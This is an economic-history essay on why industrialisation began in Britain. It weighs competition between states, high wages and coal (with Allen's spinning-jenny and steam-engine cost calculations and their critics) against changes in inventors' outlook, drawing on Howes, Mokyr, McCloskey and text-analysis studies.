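In 1779, Lancashire magistrates refused to give way to rioters who were breaking cotton machines. They resolved that if Parliament banned the machines, foreigners would set them up instead and take Britain's trade. The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed a general version of this argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), under the name "military–economic adaptationism". Societies can choose which techniques to use, but those that choose badly must copy their rivals or lose wars or markets to them. Over time, economic and military competition leaves societies with fewer real choices, since one adopter is enough to put pressure on all the others.

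Dafoe means this to hold at a large scale and under strong competition, so a single town or a sheltered country may be an exception for generations. The technique must also give its users a noticeable advantage over their rivals. A better cannon does so within one war, but printing may take a century to make a country richer, and few rulers plan that far ahead. This may be why the Ottomans, who fought European armies for centuries, copied European guns much faster than European presses.

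Acemoglu and Robinson add a foreign threat to their model, which can reverse the ruler's decision. The strong but not secure ruler in the table expects 100 coins if he refuses the technique and 88 if he accepts. If a neighbour has a 30 per cent chance of conquering his country if it stays backward, but only a 15 per cent chance if it adopts the technique, refusing is worth 70 coins and accepting about 75. He therefore accepts the technique, even though it is as dangerous to him at home as before.

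Japan's rulers faced this choice in the mid-nineteenth century. Britain's defeat of China in 1842 had alarmed them, and in 1853 American warships arrived in Tokyo Bay to demand that Japan open its ports. Within months the shogun's government lifted a 1635 ban on building large ships. Its opponents overthrew it in 1868, but Acemoglu and Robinson cite the historian Philip Curtin's view that either side would probably have followed similar policies. The new government quickly absorbed Western technology. It also abolished the power of the regional lords and left much of industry to a few wealthy families with close ties to officials, which reduced the danger that industrialisation would create rivals. Alexander II of Russia changed course in the same way after losing the Crimean War in 1856, building railways on a large scale and freeing the serfs.

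Competition had little effect on Japan until rivals could reach it, and has even less effect where one authority rules a whole region. Hoffmann could take a ribbon loom to Basel, but a Ming merchant who objected to the ban on private voyages had no independent Chinese port to sail from, so he had to smuggle. There was also no neighbouring Chinese state that could grow rich on the trade the emperor had forbidden.

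The economist Romeiro (2020) argues in *Why the Industrial Revolution was a civilizational path dependent phenomenon* that the powerful in every earlier civilisation, including China, eventually stifled innovations that threatened the established order. Like Needham, he thinks Europeans escaped this partly because they had competing states, and he adds that independent bodies such as guilds and universities divided power further.

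This is too sweeping. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a secure emperor has good reason to welcome a useful technique, and a Song emperor did distribute better rice to his farmers. But under a single authority, the fate of a technique depends on one ruler's decision. If that decision is bad, the ruler's subjects can't see what they are missing by looking at a more successful neighbour, and the ruler faces no rival army that would force him to reconsider.

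Some historians doubt that competition between states helped Europe at all. Romeiro cites Peter Perdue, who rejects the idea that it encouraged innovation, and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Bin Wong, who think China's institutions were, if anything, better for growth than Europe's. Wars between rival states destroyed a great deal of wealth, and Europe had been divided for about a thousand years before anyone there built a cotton mill. Competition doesn't explain why people in Britain were the first to build the new machines, though it explains fairly well why a ruler could not block them for long once his neighbours were using them.

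## Britain, 1600 to 1850: whether the new machines paid

English productivity began to rise around 1600, more than a century before Newcomen's engine and more than 160 years before the spinning jenny, the first widely used machine for spinning cotton. If this date is right, the famous machines can't explain why growth began, though they may explain why it continued.

The date comes from Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025). Wages alone could not establish it, because in a Malthusian economy wages also depend on how many people share the land. Plagues, above all the Black Death of 1348, halved England's population between 1300 and 1450. Real wages rose steeply, although people were no better at producing things, and fell again as the population recovered.

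Bouscasse and colleagues therefore estimate how much a larger population lowers wages, and treat whatever is left over as productivity. In the simplest version of their model:

log(wage) = constant + log(productivity) − α × log(population)

They estimated α by comparing the 1340s with the 1360s, assuming that the Black Death outweighed every other influence on wages between those decades. The result, 0.70, means that halving the population raises wages by about 62 per cent (2 to the power 0.7 is 1.62) even if productivity does not change. By 1630 England had returned to almost exactly the wages and population of 1300, so productivity was no higher than it had been more than three centuries earlier. After 1630, wages were higher than the earlier relationship between wages and population would predict.

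Their final estimates come from a fuller model, which includes capital and lets land become less important as coal replaced energy sources that needed land. Productivity growth was zero between 1250 and 1590, about 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. At 2 per cent a decade, productivity would rise by about 15 per cent over a 70-year life, which is easy to miss, and by nearly half over two centuries.

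The simple model gives 4 and 19 per cent a decade for the two periods of growth, so the size of the later acceleration depends heavily on how one treats land. Steam power was one reason land became less important, so the lower figure leaves out part of what engines contributed. It is also uncertain when growth began. Bouscasse and colleagues put the chance that it began before the Civil War of the 1640s at 59 per cent, and before the revolution of 1688 at 73 per cent. Other economic historians disagree with the overall pattern. Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors find slow growth in income per head from 1270 onwards, while Gregory Clark estimates that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth.

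Even slow growth could make people richer for a long time, because England's population responded to higher incomes much more slowly than the population of the valley with the new plough. A doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and after a plague the population took more than a century to recover half its losses. Goldstone's efflorescences are easier to understand if the Malthusian effect was this weak.

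### An engine for coal mines

Fuel costs support Devereaux's claim that the first steam engines were worth running only at coal mines. Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, put his first successful engine to work near Dudley, in the English Midlands, in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, and a jet of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then pushed the piston down, which tipped a heavy beam and raised the pump rods hanging from its other end. The weight of the rods pulled the piston back up, the cylinder refilled with steam, and the cycle repeated about twelve times a minute.

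The engine wasted fuel because the cold water chilled the cylinder at every stroke, so much of the heat in the next steam went into reheating the metal. Early engines burned about 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, the work one horsepower does in an hour. The Dudley engine produced about 5.5 horsepower, so if it ran day and night at that rate, it burned more than two and a half tons of coal a day.

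A colliery owner could tolerate the engine's coal consumption because he had heaps of small coal that nobody would pay to cart away. John Desaguliers, who wrote an early account of the engine, reported that one Warwickshire colliery had been spending £900 a year on horses to raise its water, and that an engine did the job for £150. The engine was much more expensive to run for an owner who had to bring coal over bad roads, since carting it ten miles could double its price.

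The table shows the cost of fuelling a 5.5-horsepower engine for 24 hours at two illustrative coal prices. The consumption figures come from Robert Allen's book *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009).

| Engine | Pounds of coal per horsepower-hour | Tons a day | Fuel cost at 4 shillings a ton | Fuel cost at 20 shillings a ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's, 1720s | 45 | 2.65 | 10.6 shillings | 53.0 shillings |
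| Smeaton's, 1770s | 17.6 | 1.04 | 4.1 shillings | 20.7 shillings |
| Watt's, 1770s | 8.8 | 0.52 | 2.1 shillings | 10.4 shillings |

A Watt engine used about a fifth as much coal as an early Newcomen engine, so its fuel cost about the same with coal at 20 shillings as a Newcomen engine's did with coal at 4 shillings. Each saving in fuel therefore made engines worth having in more places.

Collieries paid for much of the work behind these savings. By 1733 there were about a hundred Newcomen engines, and each one gave its builder an income and some experience. The engineer John Smeaton measured engines around Newcastle and experimented with a small one of his own. With better proportions and better-made parts, but no new principle, he cut coal consumption by more than half compared with the early engines. He could hardly have done so without working engines to measure.

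James Watt, an instrument maker at Glasgow University, was repairing a model Newcomen engine in the winter of 1763–64 when he noticed how much steam it wasted. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate cold vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. His first backer, John Roebuck, had a coal mine to drain. Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer, later took over Roebuck's share, and the partners charged customers a third of what they saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine. Collieries had little to save because their coal was so cheap, so Boulton and Watt found many of their early customers in Cornwall, where the owners of tin and copper mines had to ship coal from Wales.

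British engineers spent about seventy years making steam engines more efficient, largely at the expense of mine owners, before Watt adapted the engine to turn a wheel in the 1780s and mill owners began to buy it. In a country with no coal mines to drain, someone would have had to finance those years without any sales. That explains a country's lack of steam power much better than a lack of interest does. The aeolipile was never useful enough to attract buyers who would fund its improvement.

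### Allen's sum for the spinning jenny

Allen applies the same reasoning to the industrial revolution as a whole. Labour was expensive in Britain and coal was cheap, so a machine that saved labour by using more coal or capital could pay there and lose money elsewhere. Perfecting a machine takes years of costly work, and people had no reason to do it in a country where the machine would not pay. Allen found that the ratio of wages to the cost of capital was similar in England and France at the end of the Middle Ages, but by the eighteenth century it was up to two and a half times as high in England as in France.

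His most detailed example, in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (Allen 2007), is the spinning jenny. James Hargreaves, an illiterate hand-loom weaver from Lancashire, built the first one in the mid-1760s. At a spinning wheel, a woman drew out the cotton with one hand while a single spindle twisted it. On the jenny, one wheel turned a whole row of spindles, and a sliding bar with clamps drew out all the threads at once. The Chinese hemp machine had never had to do this drawing. A jenny with 24 spindles cost about 70 shillings, while few spinning wheels were worth more than one shilling.

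To decide whether this was a good buy, Allen imagines a woman who spins at home for 250 days a year but only for 40 per cent of each day, which makes 100 full days. He assumes that the jenny triples what she can spin in an hour. If she spins no more yarn than before, the labour she saves each year is

250 × 0.4 × (1 − 1/3) = 66.7 days

Allen values these days at a spinner's wage and subtracts the cost of repairs, which he sets at a tenth of the purchase price. He assumes that the jenny lasts ten years. The rate of return, r, is then the interest rate at which ten years of savings are worth exactly what the jenny cost:

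price = sum over years t = 1 to 10 of (wage × days saved − repairs) / (1 + r)ᵗ

If she could borrow at a lower rate than r, the jenny would pay.

| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Daily wage of a full-time spinner | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Price in days' wages | 134 | 311 |
| Value of 66.7 days saved | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Yearly repairs | 84 pence | 280 sous |
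| Yearly saving after repairs | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| Rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |

For India the return is −5.2 per cent, so the buyer would not have got her money back. Other investments yielded about 15 per cent, and Allen thinks spinners would have wanted at least that much. So an English spinner would have bought the jenny, but a French or Indian one would not.

Several of these inputs are guesses. Allen found prices only for larger workshop jennies, so he halved them. He took the repair costs from a spinning machine that the Indian government promoted in the 1950s. For eighteenth-century India he had neither a price for a jenny nor a wage for women, and he estimated both from other prices and men's wages. He allowed for some of this uncertainty by varying the hours and the gain in productivity. The English return then ranged from 12 to 59 per cent, and the French return reached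 15 per cent only under the most favourable assumptions.

Adoption in the two countries roughly matched what the calculation predicts. Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies by 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, almost all in state-aided factories. The French knew about the jenny. John Holker, an English exile who served as the French government's inspector of foreign manufactures, sent his son to Lancashire for one in 1771, and officials tried to popularise copies. Cottage spinners still did not adopt it. Since they could see the machine and nobody stopped them from buying it, this is unusually good evidence for the "no payoff" explanation.

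### If the spinner keeps spinning

In Allen's calculation, a woman who used to spin for 100 days a year buys an expensive spinning jenny and uses it for only 33. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, object that nobody would buy a jenny to use it so little. Spinners were paid by the amount they spun, and Allen himself says they bought jennies to earn more.

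If she instead keeps working 100 days a year and spins three times as much yarn at the old rate of pay, she gains 200 days' wages a year, not 66.7. The return rises to 139 per cent in England and 54 per cent in France. Allen noted in *The Spinning Jenny* (2011) that the jenny would still have been much more profitable in England, but the French return was high enough that a spinner there should have bought one too.

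Allen later conceded, in *Spinning their Wheels* (2018), that it was more realistic to hold her hours fixed. He rebuilt his model to include the other work that goes into yarn, and again found that the jenny paid in England but not in France. Before spinning, cotton has to be cleaned and carded (combed into a loose strand). By Allen's figures, a pound of cotton yarn took 2.07 days by hand, of which spinning took one. If a jenny cuts the spinning to a third of a day, the whole job still takes 1.40 days, so a woman who does all of it herself can make only about 48 per cent more yarn in the same time. With the prices and wages in the table above, that gives a return of roughly 22 per cent in England and −10 per cent in France.

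This reply works only if the spinner has to card the cotton herself. If she could hire a neighbour to card at the usual rate, she could spend all her time at the jenny, and the jenny would again pay in both countries. So the French result depends on how easily a cottage spinner could get three times as much carded cotton, which nobody in this debate has measured.

She also had to sell the extra yarn. In a later paper, *The Spinning Jenny and the Guillotine*, Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese argue that a labour-saving machine paid only where sales grew enough to cover its cost, and that for some time this happened only in England. This explanation doesn't require exceptionally high English wages, but it is still about whether the machine paid.

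### What spinners earned

Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, dispute that English spinners were well paid. In the wage series Allen used, a full-time spinner's daily earnings rise from 2.25 pence in 1589 to 8 pence in 1750 and 12 pence in the early 1770s. Many of the earlier figures came from pamphlets whose writers wanted to promote one branch of the cloth trade. Later historians also assumed that a woman could spin about a pound of fibre a day.

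Humphries and Schneider looked for records of how much women spun. A cashbook from the business of Thomas Griggs, an Essex cloth manufacturer, lists payments to 69 spinners in 1758 and 1759, who averaged 3.4 pounds of wool a week. One spinner, Widow Watson, brought in 63 pounds over 32 weeks. In a parish scheme at Marlborough, cotton spinners averaged 1.5 pounds a week. Humphries and Schneider conclude that spinning was badly paid and that wages did not rise much before the jenny appeared. They suspect that employers had the power to hold pay down. Griggs's accounts support this, since he often paid about 7 pence a pound for work with a standard rate of about 10.

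Allen replies that these records don't show how many hours the women worked. He had never claimed that the average spinner earned 8 pence a day. He estimates that she worked 40 per cent of full time and earned 3.2 pence, which he says agrees well with Humphries and Schneider's figures after 1730. He adds that charity schemes and spinning schools were full of people who spun badly, which was often why they were there. This last objection is fair for the parish records but not for the Griggs cashbook, since Griggs ran a business.

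The two sides therefore roughly agree on how much a spinner earned but disagree about how long she worked to earn it. Humphries and Schneider point out that if most married women had spun part-time, single women should have produced far more than married women, but they produced at most 25 per cent more. Allen answers that both groups may have worked part-time. In a further reply, Humphries and Schneider object that his evidence on hours includes a report on spinners in twentieth-century India. His evidence also includes an English source, Frederick Eden, who wrote in 1797 that a healthy woman without a family could spin a pound a day and a woman with a family only two and a half pounds a week.

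Allen offers two new pieces of evidence that spinning a pound of cotton a day was realistic. According to an 1823 history of the trade, spinning a pound cost 9 pence in 1760. Allen divides this by a female servant's daily wage of about 8.3 pence and gets 1.09 days a pound. This is nearly circular, since it assumes that spinners earned as much as servants, which Humphries and Schneider deny. The other source is more useful. In the 1890s American officials tracked down people who still remembered making cloth by hand, and their answers work out at 1.15 days a pound.

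The dispute about hours matters because the yearly saving from a jenny depends on the wage multiplied by the days worked. A low-paid woman who spins all day may therefore gain as much from a jenny as a well-paid woman who spins for part of the day. The next table puts the disputed figures into the calculation. Only the first two rows are published results.

| Assumption | Return in England | Return in France |
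|---|---|---|
| Allen's original sum | 38% | 2.5% |
| Same hours as before, three times the yarn | 139% | 54% |
| Same hours as before, but she does her own carding | 22% | −10% |
| Original sum, with an English wage of 3.2 pence | 9% | 2.5% |
| Original sum, but full-time work in both countries and an English wage of 3.2 pence | 53% | 42% |

Lowering only the assumed wage makes the jenny a poor investment even in England. But Humphries and Schneider combine low pay with long hours, which makes it highly profitable. If French spinners also worked full days for 9 sous, the jenny would have been profitable in France too. That would undermine Allen's explanation for the difference between the countries, although the English would still have had good reason to buy the machine.

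The timing is a problem for Allen too. In his later work he dates a sharp rise in the profitability of spinning machinery to the late seventeenth century, and he has dropped the peak of 12 pence from his wage series. If he is right, a spinning machine would have been profitable for two generations or more before Hargreaves built one. John Wyatt and Lewis Paul reportedly spent £50,000 to £60,000 in the 1740s trying to spin cotton with rollers, but they failed. Since they had the incentive and evidently the money, they must have lacked something else.

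### Mechanics and low wages

The economic historians Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda think skilled mechanics were decisive. In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (2023), they compared the 41 counties of England between the 1760s and the 1830s to see which initial characteristics predicted industrial growth. They measured mechanical skill largely from apprenticeship records. They found that industry grew where wages had been low and mechanical skill high. Literacy, banks and closeness to coal predicted growth only weakly.

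In the north of England, high wages followed industry, and farm wages there overtook those in the south. According to James Caird's survey *English Agriculture in 1850–51*, a labourer in the northern counties earned 6 shillings and 9 pence a week around 1770, and one in the southern counties earned 7 shillings and 6 pence. By 1850 the northern labourer earned 11 shillings and 6 pence and the southern one 8 shillings and 5 pence.

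Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda still give coal a role. The early textile mills ran mostly on water, so they did not need to be near a coalfield. But over several centuries cheap coal had helped Britain develop many trades that worked with hot metal, and people learned the skills to build machines in these trades. Richard Arkwright, who patented a successful roller-spinning machine in 1769, worked with a clockmaker. Watt patented his condenser in the same year but struggled to get an accurate cylinder until the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a new boring machine in 1774. Mine owners would have welcomed an engine that used less coal before then, but Watt could not sell them one while its cylinder leaked.

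Allen could reply that he was comparing countries, while the study compares counties. A manufacturer who could buy the same machine in Lancashire or Kent would set it up where wages were lower, and Lancashire wages may still have been high by French standards. This is a reasonable defence of his claim about France, but it is less convincing about invention, because Hargreaves and Arkwright both came from Lancashire, where people had less reason to save labour than southerners did. But the study covers only 41 counties, and a few northern ones had most of the textile industry, so skill may be a proxy for something else those counties shared.

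The same three historians had argued in 2014 that British workers were better paid because they were better fed and got more done. A worker who earns twice as much and produces twice as much costs no more per unit of output, so high wages of this kind give employers no reason to buy machines. For spinning, however, Allen can cite a French source that puts a good spinner's output at a pound a day, the same as the English figure. If spinners in both countries produced a pound a day, the English spinner cost more per pound.

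### How far profit explains the machines

Profit explains the early history of the steam engine very well. A French or Chinese mine owner with no cheap coal or flooded pit had little reason to buy one, so we don't need to assume that he lacked ambition or ideas.

The jenny is a more doubtful case. The French had it but mostly ignored it, which suggests that it didn't pay in their cottages. The wage gap explains this only on certain assumptions about hours and carding, and demand for yarn may explain it just as well. Allen's calculation also explains who bought the machine better than it explains who invented it. Hargreaves needed about three years and, by Allen's estimate, no more than £500 to perfect the jenny. Robert Peel, a small farmer who also put out cotton to weavers, supported him at first. Hargreaves then lost several machines to mobs and could not enforce his patent, so he kept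 little of what spinners gained from his work.

The "no payoff" explanation works least well for the beginning of growth, which came before any of these machines. Bouscasse and colleagues treat Allen's theory as an account of how growth continued and what direction it took. The high wages and large coal industry in his theory were themselves partly results of growth in the seventeenth century. Prices also can't explain why a machine that would already have been profitable for decades appeared when it did, or why inventors in the 1760s were working on watches, nails and cotton at the same time, although the prices in these trades had little in common.

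## Britain, 1600 to 1850: whether people began to look for improvements

Inventors in eighteenth-century Britain improved gardens, pottery, cement, surgery and chimney-sweeping, as well as watches, nails and cotton. Some writers think inventors worked in so many trades either because more people had come to want to get ahead or because more people had started to look for better methods.

### Weber's savers and McClelland's schoolbooks

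The best-known account of such a change is about religion. In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), Max Weber began by observing that Protestants in Germany owned more businesses and held more skilled jobs than Catholics. Calvinists believed that God had already decided whom to save. Weber argued that this belief made them anxious for signs of God's favour, and that they found one in steady success at work. They thought it sinful to spend their profits on pleasure, so they reinvested them.

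Later tests have weakened this theory. Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann (2009) compared 452 Prussian counties in 1871 and found that the Protestant ones were richer, but that higher literacy could explain almost all of the gap. Davide Cantoni (2015) followed 272 German cities from 1300 to 1900 and found that the Protestant ones grew no faster than the Catholic ones. Even if Weber was right about Calvinists, his theory explains why a weaver might work long hours and save his money, but not why he would try to improve his loom.

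In *The Achieving Society* (1961), the American psychologist David McClelland argued that economies grow when many people have a high "need for achievement", a wish to do things well by some standard of excellence. He could not test whole nations, so he tried to measure this motivation through the stories in their children's readers. His scorers counted achievement themes in 21 stories per country, covering 23 countries around 1925 and about 40 around 1950. A story about a boy building a boat would count if he wanted to build a good one, rather than to please his friends.

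McClelland then predicted how fast each country's electricity use should have grown, given where it started, and compared this with actual growth. The 1925 scores had a correlation of 0.53 with growth up to 1950, so they accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation. With only 23 countries, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 0.77. When he used national income instead of electricity, the correlation was only 0.25. The 1950 scores also predicted growth in electricity use between 1952 and 1958.

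Lorenz Finison (1976) and Allan Mazur and Eugene Rosa (1977) compared the 1950 scores with growth over a longer period and found no reliable relationship. The original correlation also had another possible explanation, since a government that plans to build factories may also want schoolbooks about hard-working children.

In 1961, Norman Bradburn and David Berlew applied McClelland's method to England. They scored plays, ballads and accounts of sea voyages from 1400 to 1830 for achievement themes, and compared the scores with the growth of coal shipments to London. The scores seemed to rise and fall about 50 years before the growth in shipments did. But they used periods of about 50 years, which give only eight or nine points to compare, and two short series that rise and fall are easy to match if one can choose the delay between them.

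### Kay's shuttle again

Anton Howes claims that most people never think of improving anything, however ambitious they are. In *Is Innovation in Human Nature?*, he describes a conference where name tags kept flipping to the blank side. Everyone wanted to know who they were talking to, and a pen costs next to nothing, but only one person in hundreds had written their name on both sides.

Howes relies more on John Kay's flying shuttle than on the flipped name tag, which is a very small nuisance. Cloth wider than a man's reach had needed two weavers, who threw the shuttle to each other. Kay added boxes and a cord that let one man do it alone. Howes quotes the inventor Bennet Woodcroft, who marvelled that millions of skilled weavers had worked for more than five thousand years without speeding up the work.

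Kay's version was a little more complicated than wood and string. His patent describes a shuttle on four wheels that ran along a board about nine feet long. He also knew looms unusually well because, according to EBSCO's *John Kay*, he had trained as a maker of reeds, the combs that press each new thread into place. But a medieval wheelwright could have made the parts, so lack of means doesn't explain why the invention took so long.

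Low returns may explain some of it. If weaving takes only 20 of the 100 hours that go into a piece of cloth, as in the Roman example, a weaver who doubles his speed saves only 10 hours. He also uses yarn twice as fast. Economic Historian's *A Myth of Machines* cites William Radcliffe, who wrote in 1828 that a weaver with a flying shuttle used as much yarn as five to eight people could spin. A medieval weaver with a flying shuttle who could not get that much yarn would have spent part of the week waiting for it. The shuttle was therefore worth less before the spinning machines than Howes implies, though a clothier who paid two men to work a wide loom could still have saved one man's wage immediately.

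Kay plainly expected a reward, although Howes also says that he had no special incentive. He took out a patent, which a weaver in 1400 could not have hoped for, and sued people who copied him. The economist John Kay, no close relation, thinks that the inventor spent more on these lawsuits than he ever received from users. The inventor claimed that he fled to France to escape angry weavers, but the economist suspects that he was escaping his creditors, and reports that he then tried to sell the invention to the French government. The reward was poor, but the inventor could not have known that in 1733. His story is good evidence that a simple improvement went unmade for centuries, but it only weakly supports the claim that he made it without thinking of money.

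### Whom the inventors knew

Howes's wider case depends on biographies. In *How Innovation Accelerated in Britain 1651-1851*, he reports that nearly all of the 677 innovators he describes began innovating after meeting an inventor, who might be a teacher, employer, colleague, neighbour, relative or friend. He later extended the period back to 1547 in *The Spread of Improvement* (2017). According to the podcast Economics Detective (2017), the larger sample has over 1,000 people.

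Many of these inventors invented things outside their own trades. Joseph Bramah, a young cabinet-maker, watched his employers improve toilets and went on to invent locks and hydraulic presses. The physician Erasmus Darwin improved carriages and influenced Richard Lovell Edgeworth, who worked on farm machinery and telegraphs. Such moves between fields are Howes's best evidence that inventors passed on something more general than particular techniques, because most pupils should have stayed in the same line of work if techniques were all they had learned. General mechanical skill would also have helped a cabinet-maker who turned to locks, but it can't explain the lawyer in the sample who developed artillery.

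Howes studied only people who became innovators, so we don't know how many others met an inventor and never invented anything. Suppose a town of 10,000 people has 100 inventors, 90 of whom had met another inventor first. This would suggest that meeting inventors leads people to invent only if a smaller share of the other townspeople had met one.

| People in the town who had met an inventor | Share of them who invented | Share of everyone else who invented |
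|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.11% |

In the top row, people who have met an inventor are no more likely to invent than those who haven't, while in the bottom row they are 81 times as likely. Howes counts neighbours and acquaintances as contacts, so an instrument maker in eighteenth-century London would almost certainly have known an inventor. Biographers also look for the people who influenced an inventor, but they did not write about weavers who met Kay and went back to their old looms.

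Inventors may also have sought each other out. A boy who already took clocks apart would have wanted a clockmaker for a master, and might have invented something under any master. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), by Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, avoids this problem with modern data. It links patents to tax records and finds that children whose families moved to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors. Small children don't choose where they live, so this is fairly good evidence that exposure matters. But the children tended to invent in the same fields as the adults around them, which suggests that they learned about a field more than they picked up a general habit of improving things.

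### Why the habit might have lasted in Britain

Song China, Renaissance Italy and the Dutch Republic also had many inventors. Howes thinks Britain differed because its inventors encouraged others to innovate. More than 80 per cent of the 677 innovators he studied tried to spread innovation by publishing, lecturing, funding others or founding societies. Van Dulken (2016), in *Innovators working together*, gives the figure as at least 83 per cent.

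A small difference in how many others each inventor inspired could have had a large effect. If each inventor inspires 1.2 new ones in the next generation, 100 inventors become about 620 after ten generations. If each inspires only 0.9, about 35 are left. This could explain why other bursts of growth faded and Britain's did not, but Howes admits that he can't explain what was unique about Britain by studying Britain alone. He would need to show that inventors in Hangzhou or Leiden inspired fewer people.

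He also has to explain where the first British inventors got the idea of improving things. According to *John Dee and "The Measurers"*, the earliest people in his sample were mostly foreigners who brought existing techniques from elsewhere. In 1553, a writer complaining about English dyes thought his countrymen were clever enough to do better, but that their "beastly blyndnesse" kept them from looking. This is about as close as a contemporary could come to saying that improvement did not occur to people.

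Howes gives a fuller account of the beginning in Mercatus Center's *Anton Howes on Trade, Innovation, and the Forgotten History of Salt*. Henry VIII paid for his wars by putting copper in the silver coins, and the money supply roughly tripled in about nine years. A small group of merchants and officials understood why prices were rising. They backed voyages of exploration, hoping to earn silver, and hired Germans who knew how to separate the copper from the silver. The Germans also brought mining and metalworking skills.

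If this is right, the English began to look for improvements around the middle of the sixteenth century, early enough to help explain why productivity rose from about 1600. But outlook was only part of the explanation, because the reformers also badly needed silver, which gave them a reason to look for new methods, and they had to import the skills to use them.

### What mechanics gained from inventing

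In the Brown Political Review interview *Anton Howes on the Industrial Revolution*, Howes says inventors spread a passion for invention more than a belief that it would pay. He points to naval officers who devised new ways of signalling between ships and could hardly have expected to make much money from them. Some famous inventors were also hopeless at business, or took no interest in it.

The skilled workers who made inventions practical seem to have been more careful about money. In *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011) collected information on 759 mechanics and engineers. Most were people who improved and debugged other people's machines, whom they call "tweakers", or who could build and maintain them accurately, rather than people who made great breakthroughs. Nearly all such skill came from apprenticeship, and formal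 schooling mattered little.

More than 40 per cent of the 759 never took out a patent, but they had good commercial reasons not to, so this doesn't mean they didn't care about profit. Many of them kept their methods secret or relied on reaching the market first. A patent for England alone also cost more than £100, which was more than most skilled workers earned in a year.

The secrecy conflicts with Howes's claim that British innovators very rarely kept secrets. The two findings are partly compatible, because a man could give public lectures on steam and still lock his workshop door. Meisenzahl and Mokyr also found that skilled workmen often published their work and joined in debates about technology. But people who published are easier for historians to find than people who kept quiet, so both samples probably exaggerate how open inventors were. Meisenzahl and Mokyr warn that their sample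 is not representative and that textile workers followed different patterns from the rest, so it is risky to generalise from Kay and Hargreaves to other trades.

Their study, like the later one of English counties that Mokyr co-wrote, attributes Britain's lead largely to its skilled workers. Watt complained in 1765 that smith-work was his main hindrance in building engines. A Swiss visitor wrote in 1727 that English workmen were not inventive but could finish admirably what the French and Germans had invented. Foreign governments and manufacturers recruited these workers throughout the period, although British law prohibited them from emigrating until 1824. This explanation is based on ability, but it doesn't rule out a change in outlook, since a workshop could teach an apprentice both to file metal accurately and to look for a better way of doing it.

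### Belief in progress and respect for traders

Joel Mokyr, who co-wrote that study, also thinks educated Europeans changed their minds about what knowledge was for. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), he argues that followers of Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton came to believe that people could understand nature and use that understanding to improve their lives. The belief spread among scholars across Europe because they exchanged letters and criticised each other's work. It mattered most in Britain because Britain had the craftsmen to put it to use.

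The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey puts more weight on what people thought of merchants and inventors. In three books published between 2006 and 2016, she argues that people in north-western Europe, first the Dutch and then the British, stopped looking down on trade and began to speak of it with respect. In her account, many more ordinary people tried things once they had the dignity and freedom to do so.

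Howes uses the image of a rock on a lawn to explain how he and McCloskey differ. In her account, somebody lifts the rock and the grass can grow. In his, inventors are weeds that grow under the rock until they push it aside, winning respect and better laws by campaigning for them. McCloskey assumes that many people would have liked to invent or trade before they had permission, which Howes denies. Her theory is also partly about incentives, because respect can be a reward in itself.

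Mokyr is closer to Howes, since both think people had to acquire a new belief. But the belief Mokyr describes was about nature and began with scholars, while the one Howes describes needed no science and could pass from one carpenter to another. If Mokyr is right, books about science and industry should have become more optimistic before industry took off, and these ideas should have reached people who made things.

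### Optimism in printed books

The largest test of this, *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress* (Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues, 2026), is based on computer word counts from 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900.

The method, as Almelhem and colleagues describe it in a 2024 draft based on 173,031 works, has three steps:

- A program ignores the order of the words and looks for words that often occur in the same books. It found 60 topics this way, and the topics that most often occurred together formed three groups, which they labelled science, religion and political economy. Each book then got a weight for how much of each language it used.
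- Each book got a progress score for how often it used words that dictionaries and thesauruses associate with progress.
- Each book also got an industrial score, based on words from the indexes of a machinery handbook published between 1877 and 1903.

They found that books with more industrial language also came to use more of the language of progress. The effect was strongest in books that mixed science with political economy, which were probably written for readers beyond scholars. Books written in purely scientific language were roughly neutral. This supports Mokyr's idea that practical people picked up the new belief, but gives less support to his idea that it came from scientists.

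In 2023, Almelhem and colleagues wrote that in the seventeenth century the language of science separated from that of religion and industrial books became more optimistic. But with the larger set of books, they date the separation to the mid-eighteenth century and the optimism to some time after 1700. The later date for the separation fits better with Peter Grajzl and Peter Murrell's *A Macroscope of English Print Culture, 1530-1700*, which used 57,863 texts and found no sign that scientific writing was becoming less religious before 1700.

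Productivity in Britain probably began to rise around 1600. If books became more optimistic only in the eighteenth century, the optimism can't have started the growth and may have been a response to it. After three generations of growth, people had good reason to believe in progress. Their optimism could still have helped to cause the faster growth after 1800.

Print may also lag behind conversation. The scores may miss early industrial writing, because a machinery handbook from the 1870s is a poor guide to the words a millwright used in 1620. Words changed meaning too. The historian Paul Slack found that English writers mostly used "improvement" for farming until the end of the seventeenth century, and only later used it more widely. More fundamentally, the study covers only books printed in England. Mokyr thinks the belief in progress was European, and without French or Dutch books for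 comparison, we can't tell whether the English were more optimistic than anyone else.

### Telling outlook from reward

If people were only responding to bigger rewards, inventors should have worked in trades where wages, prices or sales had risen. If their outlook had changed, they should also have made improvements that would have paid just as well a century earlier. The wide range of British inventions seems to favour a change of outlook, but bigger rewards might also explain it. Some rewards grew in every trade at once, because the home market was expanding and more people could afford something new.

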